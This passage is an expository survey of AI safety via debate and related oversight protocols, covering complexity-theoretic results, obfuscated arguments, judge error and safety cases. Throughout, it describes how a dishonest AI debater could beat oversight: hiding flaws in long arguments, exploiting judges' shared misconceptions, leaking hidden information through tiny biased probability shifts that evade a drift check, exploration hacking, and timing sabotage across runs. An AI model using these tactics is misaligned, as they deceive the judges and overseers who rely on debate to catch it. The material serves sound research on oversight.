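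Perfect play also requires a judge good enough to recognise the winner. Irving and colleagues tried a small version of debate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Their judge was an image classifier that saw only six light pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When two players took turns revealing the pixels, one defending the true digit and the other a false one, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time. With four pixels, these figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent.

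These figures are for a liar who had to commit to a digit at the start. When the liar could switch digits during the game and win with any wrong one, the honest player won only 74.4 percent of games with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. Even with the commitment, some lie beat the truth on about one image in nine, so lying would be the best policy on those images. Many successful lies passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The players could reveal only light pixels, so the honest player couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

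### Cross-examination

Changing one's story was also a problem in debates between people. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics questions before judges who didn't know the subject. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The aim was for judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time within ten minutes. Dishonest debaters often got away with claiming to have meant whatever suited them at that point in the argument.

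Barnes and colleagues responded by letting each debater cross-examine copies of the other. A debater picks an earlier statement and questions a copy of the opponent as it was just after making that statement. The copies can't communicate, so a liar must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the honest debater fixed claims to attack, or risk contradictory answers that the honest debater can show to the judge. A developer can copy an AI debater by restoring an earlier state of the conversation, but people can only approximate this, for instance by playing in teams of two. Barnes and colleagues report that the method seemed to help in practice, but give no success rate.

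In theory, cross-examination raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP, where a "yes" answer may need an exponentially long proof. An example is a Sudoku puzzle with exponentially many squares, in which a short program computes the given numbers on demand. Alice claims that the puzzle has a solution, but it is too long for her to write out. Bob asks one copy of her for the number in one square and another copy for the number in a different square of the same row. Neither copy knows the other's question, so together their answers describe one fixed grid. If the puzzle has no solution, that grid must either repeat a number in some row, column or block or contradict a given number. Bob finds the mistake and shows the judge the one or two squares involved. Without copies, Alice could hear both questions and invent answers that fit together.

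### Other proposals and their classes

Hubinger applied the definition to several other proposals. In imitative amplification, the model learns to imitate a human who can consult the model while answering. At the optimum, the model answers every question as the human would with its help. In approval-based amplification, the human scores the model's answer by how close it comes to that assisted answer. Recursive reward modelling trains one model to predict such scores and another to maximize them. In market making, one model predicts what the human will end up believing, and a second looks for arguments that would change the prediction.

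Hubinger soon updated the list, which now reads:

| Class | Proposals that access it | Idea of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning | The model answers as the unaided human would |
| PSPACE | Debate | Two opponents narrow a dispute to one step |
| EXP | Imitative and approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making | The human asks about one memory cell at one moment |
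| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination | A debater commits to an exponentially long proof |
| All decidable problems | Amplification and market making with pointers | Messages refer to texts of unlimited length |

The first version placed amplification and reward modelling at PSPACE. In that proof, the human received the complete memory of a computation, advanced it by one step and passed the result to the model, which works only if the whole memory fits in a message. A commenter then sketched a way around this limit. What a simple computer has in memory cell 7 at step 1,000 depends on only a few facts about step 999, such as what the cell contained and which cell the machine was reading. The human asks the model for those facts and applies the machine's rule. At step 0 the human knows the answer without help, so an optimal model must be right about step 0, therefore about step 1, and so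 on. Even a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has only 302 digits, so the questions stay short and the number of steps can be exponential.

The proof for market making uses the same questions. The human listens only to arguments that derive a cell's contents from predictions about the previous step. For any wrong prediction, there is then an argument that would correct it.

Pointers remove the limit on memory. If a message can refer to a text of any length, the human can follow one link, change one symbol and pass the reference on. The protocol then covers every problem that a computer can solve given unlimited time and memory. No actual computer could store texts of unlimited length, which makes this the least realistic result in the table.

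Every entry in the table is a lower bound, so the table doesn't rank the proposals by strength. Even if some strategy is proven to work for every problem in EXP, a cleverer one might do more, as the revision showed. Ordinary debate also has an upper bound of PSPACE, but Hubinger gives no upper bounds for the other proposals. The proposals also rely on different assumptions, such as copies being unable to communicate. One commenter found the debate proof more convincing than the others because its opponents narrow a disagreement much as real debaters would. The EXP proofs have people simulate a computer one cell at a time, which nobody expects in practice.

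### Proofs from a single liar

In an interactive proof, the verifier puts random questions to a single prover instead of judging two opponents. Shamir proved in 1992 that such proofs cover all of PSPACE, a result written as IP = PSPACE. Drucker describes an interactive proof as a debate in which one of the two sides plays completely at random.

The method turns logic into arithmetic. For example, if 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression a + b − ab gives the value of the formula "A or B". Three of the four possible assignments satisfy this formula, but a prover might falsely claim that all four do.

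1. The verifier asks for the count as a function of a, with b already added up. The true function is a + 1, which gives 1 when a is 0 and 2 when a is 1, three in total. The liar needs a total of four and must send something else, such as 2a + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 as the value of a, say 7, and from then on both sides calculate with remainders after division by 101. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the lie almost certainly gives a false value here too. The true value is 8, and the liar has to defend 15.
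3. They repeat the step for b. The verifier then calculates a + b − ab for the two random values and compares the result with the prover's last claim.

An honest prover always passes, and a liar passes at most about 2 percent of the time. Each further variable adds only one short round.

Interactive proofs with two provers who can't communicate can decide every problem in NEXP, a result written as MIP = NEXP (Babai, Fortnow and Lund, 1991). The verifier can check each prover's answers against the other's, even if the two agreed beforehand to cheat.

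Interactive proofs rely less on incentives than debate does. The verifier in IP catches a lying prover regardless of what the prover wants, and the verifier in MIP does so even when both provers are working together. In debate, the judge depends on an opposing debater who wants to win. If interactive proofs worked for human judges, a company could do without the second debater.

### Judgement as a black box

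The interactive proof is unsuitable because of its last step. Suppose the formula contained a human judgement, such as whether a reviewer finds a piece of code clear. The verifier would need a value such as how clear the code would be if a certain comment were present to degree 7, but we can only ask the reviewer about the code with or without the comment.

Irving, AISI's chief scientist, argued in June 2025 that proof systems are useful for AI safety only if they work when judgement is a black box. Complexity theorists call such a box an oracle, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models human judgement as an oracle that any computation can query in one step. A theorem "relativizes" if it remains true when every party can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is.

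IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize. With a random oracle, a single prover almost certainly can't settle every problem that a polynomial-memory computer with the same oracle can solve. The verifier needs values that the oracle can't supply, because it answers only ordinary questions. MIP = NEXP doesn't relativize either, for the same reason.

Debate keeps its full power with a black-box judge because the proof of that power doesn't depend on how the judgement is made. Alice and Bob alternate choices, and the judge consults the oracle at the end, just as a Go player counts the score. The same is true of debate with cross-examination. To reach PSPACE with a black-box judge, the overseer needs two competing AIs instead of one. To reach NEXP, the overseer needs competitors who can question copies of each other, whereas ordinary proofs need only two provers kept apart. Both results require a stronger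 assumption about incentives, namely that each AI plays to win and plays perfectly.

The requirement is a rule of thumb, and Irving allows exceptions. If the verifier is a program with known code, such as a test suite, interactive proofs may still work. Buss (2024), in *Consistency for NEXP ⊈ P/poly*, notes that IP = PSPACE also holds for an oracle with an extension to low-degree polynomials, which would supply the missing values at 7. Nobody knows how to obtain such an extension for a person. A proof that relativizes can still fail in practice, because giving everyone the same oracle captures the limits of human intuition but not of the AI's.

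### How little the judge has to read

A debate of polynomial length may still be far too long for a person to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, in the question and the transcript together, to decide correctly.

Their central bound concerns circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a simple function such as "and" or "or" from two bits. Each of those bits comes from the question or from an earlier gate. If a circuit with s gates computes the answer, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits. The debate works as follows:

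1. Alice, who claims that the circuit outputs 1, writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate.
3. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ s bits, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he named the output gate and Alice wrote 0 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the correct output is 1, Alice writes the correct values and Bob has no error to name. If it is 0 and Alice writes 0 for the output gate, Bob names that gate and wins. If she writes 1 there, at least one of her values is wrong. Bob goes through the circuit from the inputs until he reaches the first wrong value. The values feeding into that gate are all correct, so its value can't follow from them, and he wins by naming it.

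For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the bound is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. The judge never learns what the rest of the circuit does. If Bob named a correct gate by mistake, the judge would see three consistent values and declare Alice the winner, however much she had lied elsewhere. The judge can decide correctly from 23 bits only because Bob has the incentive and the ability to find her mistake. Debate therefore separates incentives from information even more sharply than the audit of one fix in ten.

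The judge needs even fewer bits for a shallow circuit made of "and" and "or" gates. The players start at the output and work back towards the question. At an "or" gate, Alice picks an input that she says is 1, as she would for "there exists". At an "and" gate, Bob picks one that he says is 0, as he would for "for all". They end at a single bit of the question. If the longest path through the circuit has ten gates, the judge reads at most ten choices and that bit, 11 in all.

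Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the circuit argument to the judge. In any debate where the judge's decision is a polynomial-time calculation, one side can write out every gate of that calculation after the debate, and the other can point to an error. The new judge then checks one gate instead of reading the transcript. For every problem in PSPACE, the judge therefore needs to read at most a constant multiple of log n bits, where n is the length of the question.

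In the full theorem, the problems that a judge can decide by reading some constant multiple of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and a hint of polynomial length. The hint may depend on the length of the question but not on its content. The other direction of the proof shows that every problem such a judge can decide is in PSPACE/poly. A judge who reads a·log₂ n bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can look at fewer than nᵃ different places over all possible debates. The debaters can skip every round that the judge would never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The hint can be a table of polynomial size that describes everything the judge does.

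For a question of a million bits, the theorem bounds the number of queries only by a constant multiple of 20, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues overstate it when they conclude that around 20 are enough however complex the problem. If the smallest known circuit for the problem has n³ gates, the circuit bound is about 63 queries. The minimum is closer to 20, because a judge who must take account of every bit of the question needs at least log₂ n queries. Random choices hardly help, since a randomized judge with an error rate of at most one third still needs at least log₂ n − 3.

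In an earlier and apparently better result, Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor showed in the 1990s that a randomized verifier can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of a debate, however long the question. Drucker later shortened the debates this requires. But the constant covers only bits of the debate, and the verifier also reads the whole question. The construction also relies on the PCP theorem, by which ordinary proofs can be rewritten so that a few random checks are enough to verify them. Like IP = PSPACE, that theorem fails when human judgement is a black box.

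The circuit debate can accommodate a black box if we treat each human judgement as one large gate. But the judge must then read all of that gate's inputs. If Bob disputes a judgement about a page of code, the judge has to read the page, which contains thousands of bits instead of two. The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard they are to understand. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters who disagree about a lemma on page 1,729 of a proof, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters have to continue until they reach an inference that the judge can check without knowing what most of the words mean.

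Proving that some problem needs more queries would be a major result. If a problem in NP needed queries to at least log₂ n + 6 bits, the circuit bound would imply that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for such problems is about 5n.

### Whether anyone could build an optimal model

All these results describe optimal play, and a commenter on Hubinger's post argued that this undermines them. In the commenter's view, debate and the other proposals would at their optimum solve problems outside P, which physical machines can't do in practice. So nobody can build the optimal models, and safety arguments that rely on them don't cover any model that people could build.

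Hubinger accepted the inference but denied that it was necessarily bad news for the proposals, since researchers could look for other guarantees that hold away from equilibrium. Another commenter challenged the first premise. In the analogy, P stands for whatever the human can do unaided, so the premise becomes the claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is much less plausible. The same commenter compared the theorems to convergence proofs in reinforcement learning. Those proofs assume unlimited data and computing power, which no real system has, but they are still a reason to prefer the algorithms they cover.

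The complexity results can expose a protocol that rewards lying even under perfect play, but they are weaker evidence that a protocol will reward honesty in practice. The argument for honesty in debate depends on an opponent who finds every lie. If the best debaters anyone can build miss some lies, telling those lies may earn as much as telling the truth. Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only" and don't expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

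Other commenters doubted that complexity classes describe what people can do. The classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the question, while a person has a fixed amount of time. Multiplying a trillion numbers together is a problem in P, but no person could do it. A logic puzzle with fewer than ten conditions is easy, although puzzles of that type are among the hardest in NP. An AI may also be useful on problems that complexity theory counts as easy. One commenter imagined an AI that estimates the efficiency of a wind turbine with a fast algorithm that people hadn't got around to writing.

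### Differences that the classes ignore

Even with perfect debaters, a complexity class ranks protocols only by the answers they can secure. If the company asks what a customer owes on a certain date, there is one right answer, and debate can make giving it strictly optimal. If it asks for a repair, many different changes may charge the right amount on every date. One might be simple, while another might leave a weakness that an attacker could use later. Bob can't name a date on which either one fails, so they tie. AISI describe this as the exploitable search problem, and moving from PSPACE to NEXP doesn't help solve it.

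The company can ask further questions, for example whether the new code exposes customers' data. That breaks some of the ties, but someone has to think of each question, and the debaters must be able to show the judge the relevant facts. Irving and colleagues note that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Similarly, if an AI read customers' private messages while it worked and no log recorded this, a debate couldn't establish that it had. The complexity results assume that the question already contains every relevant fact, so this problem doesn't arise in them.

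They also assume that each question has a right answer that the protocol can reach. AISI warns that the theorems for one recent protocol, prover-estimator debate, guarantee nothing when no perfect answer exists, so the debate could output anything. AISI proposes looking for a weaker guarantee of honesty, under which a debate would return the model's best guess when certainty is impossible.

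## Debate when debaters and judges are limited

The complexity results assume that debaters can find any flaw in an opponent's argument, but real debaters often can't. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater in their physics debates could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They call this the obfuscated argument problem. It means a lie can win even when both debaters know the truth.

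### Flaws that nobody can find

Suppose Alice wants to defend a claim that both debaters know to be false. She picks another statement, A, that seems to both of them as likely to be true as false. Her argument has two parts: A is true, and if A is true then so is her claim. Exactly one part is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Bob knows that the argument fails, but he can't say where. Alice can split each part again in a similar way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 parts, one of them false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. She doesn't know which one either, so cross-examining copies of her won't expose it.

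Large numbers provide a less artificial example. A fast test can show that a 600-digit number isn't prime without finding its factors, which may be too hard for anyone to compute. Alice can still claim that the number is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. To say which half of her argument is false, Bob would have to know roughly where a factor lies. If he could do this repeatedly as Alice narrowed the range, he could factor the number.

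Suppose the judge sides with Alice unless Bob exposes an error. If Bob picks one of the 1,024 parts at random, Alice wins with her lie more than 99.9 percent of the time. If debaters who give the same answer get 1/2 each, she can expect almost twice as much from lying as from agreeing with a truthful Bob.

The judge can't solve this by believing Bob whenever he says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long argument. Honest arguments about the physics questions were long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two such arguments, and already had about 30 statements in each. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single statement to favour the honest side. One commenter suggested a further debate about whether Alice's argument is of the suspicious kind. But an expert's suspicion may come from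 having solved many similar problems, and the expert may be unable to justify it step by step to someone who hasn't.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either small enough to search or robust enough that its conclusion is false only if many of its parts are false.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* deals with arguments that are small enough to write down. The task is a computation that sometimes calls for a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. As in the circuit debate, Alice writes out every step, and Bob finds any error by working through the steps himself. The judge checks only the step Bob disputes.

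The honest debater needs little more computing time than doing the task properly would take, and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The debaters predict human judgements as they argue, and people supply actual judgements only to settle a dispute. The number of judgements people must supply stays the same however long the task is.

People don't always give the same answer, so the paper also covers judgements that vary at random. In that case, Alice states how likely each result is. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge tests it by collecting repeated judgements of that step. An honest Alice wins at least two thirds of the time. The number of repetitions doesn't grow with the length of the task. But with the constants in Holland and colleagues' restatement of the protocol, it is about 20 million, even when small errors in the judgements don't grow on their way to the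 final answer. Proofs like this rarely use the smallest constants that would work, but a developer would need far smaller ones to use the protocol.

Alice can't use the prime number trick in this protocol, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor. But the same requirement also excludes honest arguments that are too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version that people can judge is too long for the AI to produce. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. The AI that wrote it would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

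### Making Alice find Bob's mistakes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead propose a protocol that explores only one path through the argument and changes who has to find the errors. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, states how likely the parts are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice then picks a part, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits that part in the next round. In the last round, a human judgement shows how far off Bob was.

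Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten parts, one of them false. Bob can say that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, which gives every part a 90 percent chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. To earn much, Alice has to find a part he is badly wrong about. If she can only guess, she will probably pick a true part, where his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten parts again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point.

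Alice starts with a small reward that depends on how well Bob's initial estimate agrees with her answer. After each split, she gains if his new estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers. The stakes rise every round, so when an honest Alice catches Bob contradicting himself or the human judge, she gains more than she has lost.

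An honest Alice can rely on this only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing that majority takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead depends on every one of 99 parts, a single error reverses it, and ρ is 99. Bob could then move from a badly wrong estimate of the conclusion to nearly correct estimates of the parts, and Alice would earn almost nothing for noticing.

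For the billing bug, an argument that checks each of the 1,461 dates in a four-year cycle has a ρ of 1,461. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that a coding AI supply enough tests to make its code convincing even if Bob has doubts about each one. In July 2026, they corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original preprint's definition of stability.

If the debate has d levels of splitting, an honest Alice with a stable argument gets an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does, as long as she knows the answer to every part. But for any Alice, some Bob can limit her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, answering a tenth of the questions wrongly therefore lowers her average reward by only about 0.00002, while the reward in the last round can be as large as 1.

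How much computation Bob needs depends on how small a difference he must detect. The proof's bound grows with the inverse square of that difference, which is more than a billion for a difference of 0.00002. It also grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is about 33,000 for five parts and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is true only in the sense that Bob's effort doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the question.

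Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (Alice) commits to a strategy and a follower (Bob) makes the best response. The proof fixes Alice's strategy and keeps correcting Bob's estimates wherever she could exploit them, until she can no longer tell them from the truth on average. This shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him, because nobody could carry out the procedure without knowing the truth. The guarantee holds on average over questions, so Alice may still profit from lying on some of them.

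Suppose that stability and Alice's knowledge of the parts each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. Then, in any such equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. To guarantee 95 percent accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 5, each can fail on only about one question in 410,000. When Alice has no stable argument for a true claim, Bob can defeat her, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims. Developers could detect widespread failures of this kind because Alice's average reward would fall below a known threshold.

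### Sampling arguments that tolerate errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same stable arguments with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts and commits to an answer for each. Bob wins immediately if he can show that ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and Alice defends her answer to it in the same way. After d rounds, a person judges the statement they have reached.

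For example, suppose Alice argues that most papers in a field support a certain assumption by claiming that two thirds of them do. If at most half really do, at least a quarter of the papers she counts in favour don't support it, so checking one of those at random exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time. If she had listed 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single false entry would have reversed the majority, and she would have lost for making such a fragile argument.

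A false claim leads to a false part with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so one run exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this bound is 1 in 1,024, and about 3,100 runs are enough to expose the lie 95 percent of the time. But if Alice split every claim into 99 parts, checking the whole argument would mean judging about 9.5 billion statements.

This guarantee holds for each question separately. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every run whatever Bob does, so honesty is a dominant strategy for her. It is strictly better than lying only if Bob does his job, since a careless Bob might never pick a false part. His job is easy because he only has to know how Alice's argument is structured, not which of her answers are wrong, so a company could probably replace him with an ordinary program. The protocol then amounts to a spot audit with a rule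 against arguments in which a single error could go unnoticed.

The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. Suppose the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at every split. To reach the right verdict with probability 1 − ε, Bob and the judge together must consult at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgements, including any that Bob predicts himself. For 90 percent reliability with the numbers above, they need at least 820 judgements. Doubly-efficient debate uses far fewer answers from actual people, but its debaters must work through the entire argument. Within this model, Barnes and Christiano were right that we can trust only what a random search could check.

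### Judges who make mistakes

Suppose Alice and Bob debate her fix for the billing bug, and the judge rules for the wrong side with probability e. If Alice really repaired the bug (F), she wins with probability 1 − e. If she special-cased the tests (T) or did nothing (N), Bob can name a date that is still wrong, and she wins with probability e. With a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the reward gap for honesty is

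(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e.

The gap is 0.8 if the judge errs 10% of the time and 0.4 if the judge errs 30% of the time. If the judge errs half the time, the gap is zero. The verdict is then equally likely to go either way whatever Alice did, so no reward rule based on it can favour F. If the judge errs more than half the time, T earns more than F.

Adding judges helps if their errors are independent. If each of 11 judges errs with probability 0.3, the majority errs with probability 0.08, and the gap rises from 0.4 to 0.84.

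The sampling protocol is more vulnerable because, even with a perfect judge, a lying Alice loses only slightly more often than an honest one. Let p be the probability that a run based on a lie ends at a false statement. An honest Alice loses a fraction e of the runs, while a lying one loses p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, so the gap is p(1 − 2e). With p = 1/1,024 and e = 0.1, this is about 0.0008. The company also couldn't reject Alice for losing one of 3,100 runs, because even if the judge erred only once in a thousand rulings, an honest Alice would win all of them less than 5 percent of the time.

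*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes the same trade-off for a person questioning a single AI. Each additional check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Dividing a review into smaller checks therefore helps only if each check becomes easy enough to offset the increase in their number.

Adding more judges doesn't help when they share a misconception. Many people believe that every fourth year is a leap year, although 2100 won't be. If Alice's repair treats 2100 correctly, Bob can name a date in that year, and judges with this belief will rule against her. They would have ruled in favour of a repair that made the same mistake. In this dispute e is close to 1 and the gap is close to −1, even if the judges are right about almost everything else. An AI that learns which statements people misjudge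 could steer its arguments towards them.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect judges' random errors to cancel out over training, but not their systematic ones. Researchers could test judges on mathematics questions with known answers, though the results might not carry over to subjects where nobody knows the answers. They could also let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. In practice, a model would often stand in for the human judge. It would add its own errors, and it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement to help the AI being trained.

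Judges can also be right about every statement they see and still support a false conclusion. They see only the last statement on each path, so Alice could use a term in different senses in different parts of the argument without their noticing. Cross-examination can expose the inconsistency, but it isn't part of prover-estimator debate.

### What an honest verdict leaves open

Holland and colleagues give an example of a debater with a hidden aim. Alice correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but she chooses evidence that suggests neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause.

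They measure how much she can do this in the doubly-efficient protocol for variable judgements. Alice wants to convey a hidden yes-or-no fact, so she adds a small Δ to every probability she reports if the answer is yes and subtracts it if the answer is no. If Δ is small enough, Bob can't distinguish these shifts from ordinary sampling error, and they change her chance of winning by less than 3 percentage points. But the information she conveys grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of the total information in the hidden fact. In a long enough debate, individually undetectable shifts can therefore convey a lot. Since honest and slanted reports earn almost the same reward, even a slight preference for slanting them could determine what Alice does.

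Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also object when Alice's reports drift in one direction over many rounds. Checking a window of 100 rounds instead of one makes it possible to detect shifts a tenth as large, but gives the judge more work. A debater whose shifts are large enough for this check to detect wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest debater still wins at least 3 times in 5. However, the check measures only the average shift, so Alice could probably evade it by alternating upward and downward shifts in a prearranged pattern.

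Alice may also have a free choice among equally good answers, which AISI describe as the exploitable search problem. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) point out that such choices can add up even when no single failure would be catastrophic. They propose a further zero-sum game in which, at equilibrium, the AI doesn't exploit its free choices. A natural test would be whether the game makes a model trained on code with security holes write fewer of them. Debate can already discourage a harmful choice if the judge can recognise it once another AI explains it. The harder cases are those where even a good explanation wouldn't convince the judge.

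### Whether Alice can keep her evidence private

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can reward honesty on every task without revealing Alice's evidence, even though a judge can sometimes reach the right verdict after reading very little. In one of their examples, an AI has designed a drug whose structure is a trade secret, and a potential partner wants to know whether it passes certain laboratory tests. A zero-knowledge protocol would convince the partner that the drug passes without revealing anything else about it.

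Their proof replaces the laboratory with a huge table of random bits, with one row for each possible molecule and one column for each test. A zero means that the molecule passes the test. Alice claims that some row contains only zeros, and the label of that row is her secret. Anyone can look up an entry, but only by naming its row.

Suppose the table has no all-zero row. A cheating Alice could pick a row at random, pretend it is all zeros and otherwise behave as an honest Alice would. A verifier who never looks at that row sees what they would see if she were telling the truth. To catch her, the verifier must look at the row, and so must know which row it is. A verifier who can catch cheating this way will therefore also learn the row from an honest Alice.

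Adding Bob doesn't solve the problem. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell it to the judge. If only Alice knows it, we can treat Bob and the judge as a single verifier, and the same proof shows that together they must be able to work out the secret.

This only partly ties incentives back to disclosure. Bob may learn the secret while the judge still reads only a few bits, and private checks may be possible for particular tasks. The theorem also concerns protocols that reject false claims, so it doesn't directly cover payments such as the Brier score, which can make telling the truth most profitable without establishing whether the answer is right.

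The obstacle disappears if the laboratory signs each test result. Alice can then use standard cryptography to prove that she holds signed results supporting her claim, without showing them. The partner has to trust the laboratory, which still sees the molecule, but doesn't have to repeat the tests or rely on an honest opponent.

### From a winning strategy to a safe system

A developer could have a protocol in which honesty always wins and still not know whether the AI trained with it is safe to use. Buhl and colleagues set out what else the developer would have to show, in the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, perhaps by faking results. Besides a protocol that favours honesty, the argument needs support for several claims:

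- Training has brought the debaters close to their best play. A model could prevent this by avoiding strategies that it doesn't want training to reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.
- The best play produces mostly correct answers on the questions that matter. Human judgements must be good enough, and the arguments must be stable. The truth must also be something that a debater can defend step by step, which may not apply to an experienced researcher's sense of which project is promising.
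- The AI stays honest after deployment. Buhl and colleagues would keep judging its actions by debate and retraining it while it works.
- The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

To support the last claim, the company would run the AI in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time. The AI would send back a research paper, and the company would then reset everything. A version of the model trained as a checker would debate the paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time.

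The developer must then compare the AI's error rate with the number of bad actions that sabotage would take. Suppose the AI takes 2,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, an average of two per run. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and errors are independent, about one run in 20,000 reaches ten. But an AI that saved its bad actions for certain runs could reach ten in one run out of five with the same average. Resetting the data centre makes this coordination harder, but Buhl and colleagues warn that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

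Early experimental support for debate was limited. Debate had made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this result hadn't carried over to settings with little or no information gap. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, large-scale training in mathematics has since used a related method, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

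Buhl and colleagues don't think their argument is strong with the techniques available in 2025, and they limit it to settings where a small number of errors can't cause a disaster. If a single bad action could be catastrophic, retraining the AI afterwards would be too late.

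## Whether training reaches the strictly optimal behaviour

Even if a reward rule makes a real repair of the billing bug (F) strictly optimal, training may not produce an AI that does F. Buhl and colleagues raised this problem about debate, but it applies equally to outcome checks, process supervision and audits. Training may involve too few attempts to show that F earns more than special-casing the tests (T), or the AI may never try F. It may also do F throughout training and then switch to T once nobody is checking.

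### How many attempts a small gap needs

Rewards vary by chance from one attempt to the next, which can hide a small lead in expected reward. Suppose the AI makes n attempts at each of two behaviours, and the rewards for each have standard deviation σ (roughly, their typical distance from the average). The difference between the two average rewards then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of σ√(2/n). If the reward gap g is twice that, the better behaviour has the higher average about 98 percent of the time. Setting g = 2σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

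n = 8σ²/g².

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5. With σ at 0.5, detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 200 attempts at each behaviour, and detecting a gap of 0.01 takes about 20,000.

Some protocols leave much smaller reward gaps. In the sampling version of debate, with a judge who errs 10 percent of the time, an honest Alice earned only about 0.0008 more than a lying one, so it would take about 1.2 million debates of each kind to detect the difference. For a miscount of one in a paid proof with 20 variables, the number of runs needed can exceed 10²³.

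With spot audits, training needs fewer attempts than the gap in average reward suggests. Suppose the company gives a reward of 1 for each repair that the engineer reads and approves, and 0 otherwise. With a 10 percent audit, F earns 0.1 on average and T always earns 0. Only F's reward varies, so about 36 attempts at each are enough. With a 1 percent audit, it takes about 400. In both cases the engineer reads about four of the attempts at F. Multiplying the rewards by ten doesn't help, because the noise grows as much as the gap. A large penalty can outweigh the AI's own preference for T, but the AI still has to be audited enough times to learn from it.

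The calculation is a rough guide because training does not involve running a statistical test. Each attempt changes the model's parameters slightly, and chance errors partly cancel over a long run. Developers can also reduce the noise by comparing several attempts at the same task. Still, the calculation shows why a protocol with a tiny gap may be useless in practice even if its guarantee is correct.

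### Behaviours that the AI rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward attempts that the AI actually makes. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an approximate formula for how training changes the probability of a response. Apart from noise, the change at each step is

learning rate × current probability × a score for how well this response and related ones have done.

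A response with probability zero therefore stays at zero. If F starts with a probability of one in a million and the training run has 100,000 attempts, there is a 90 percent chance that the AI never tries it. Practice on related bugs can make F more likely before the AI has tried F on this bug, but that increase is also proportional to F's current probability.

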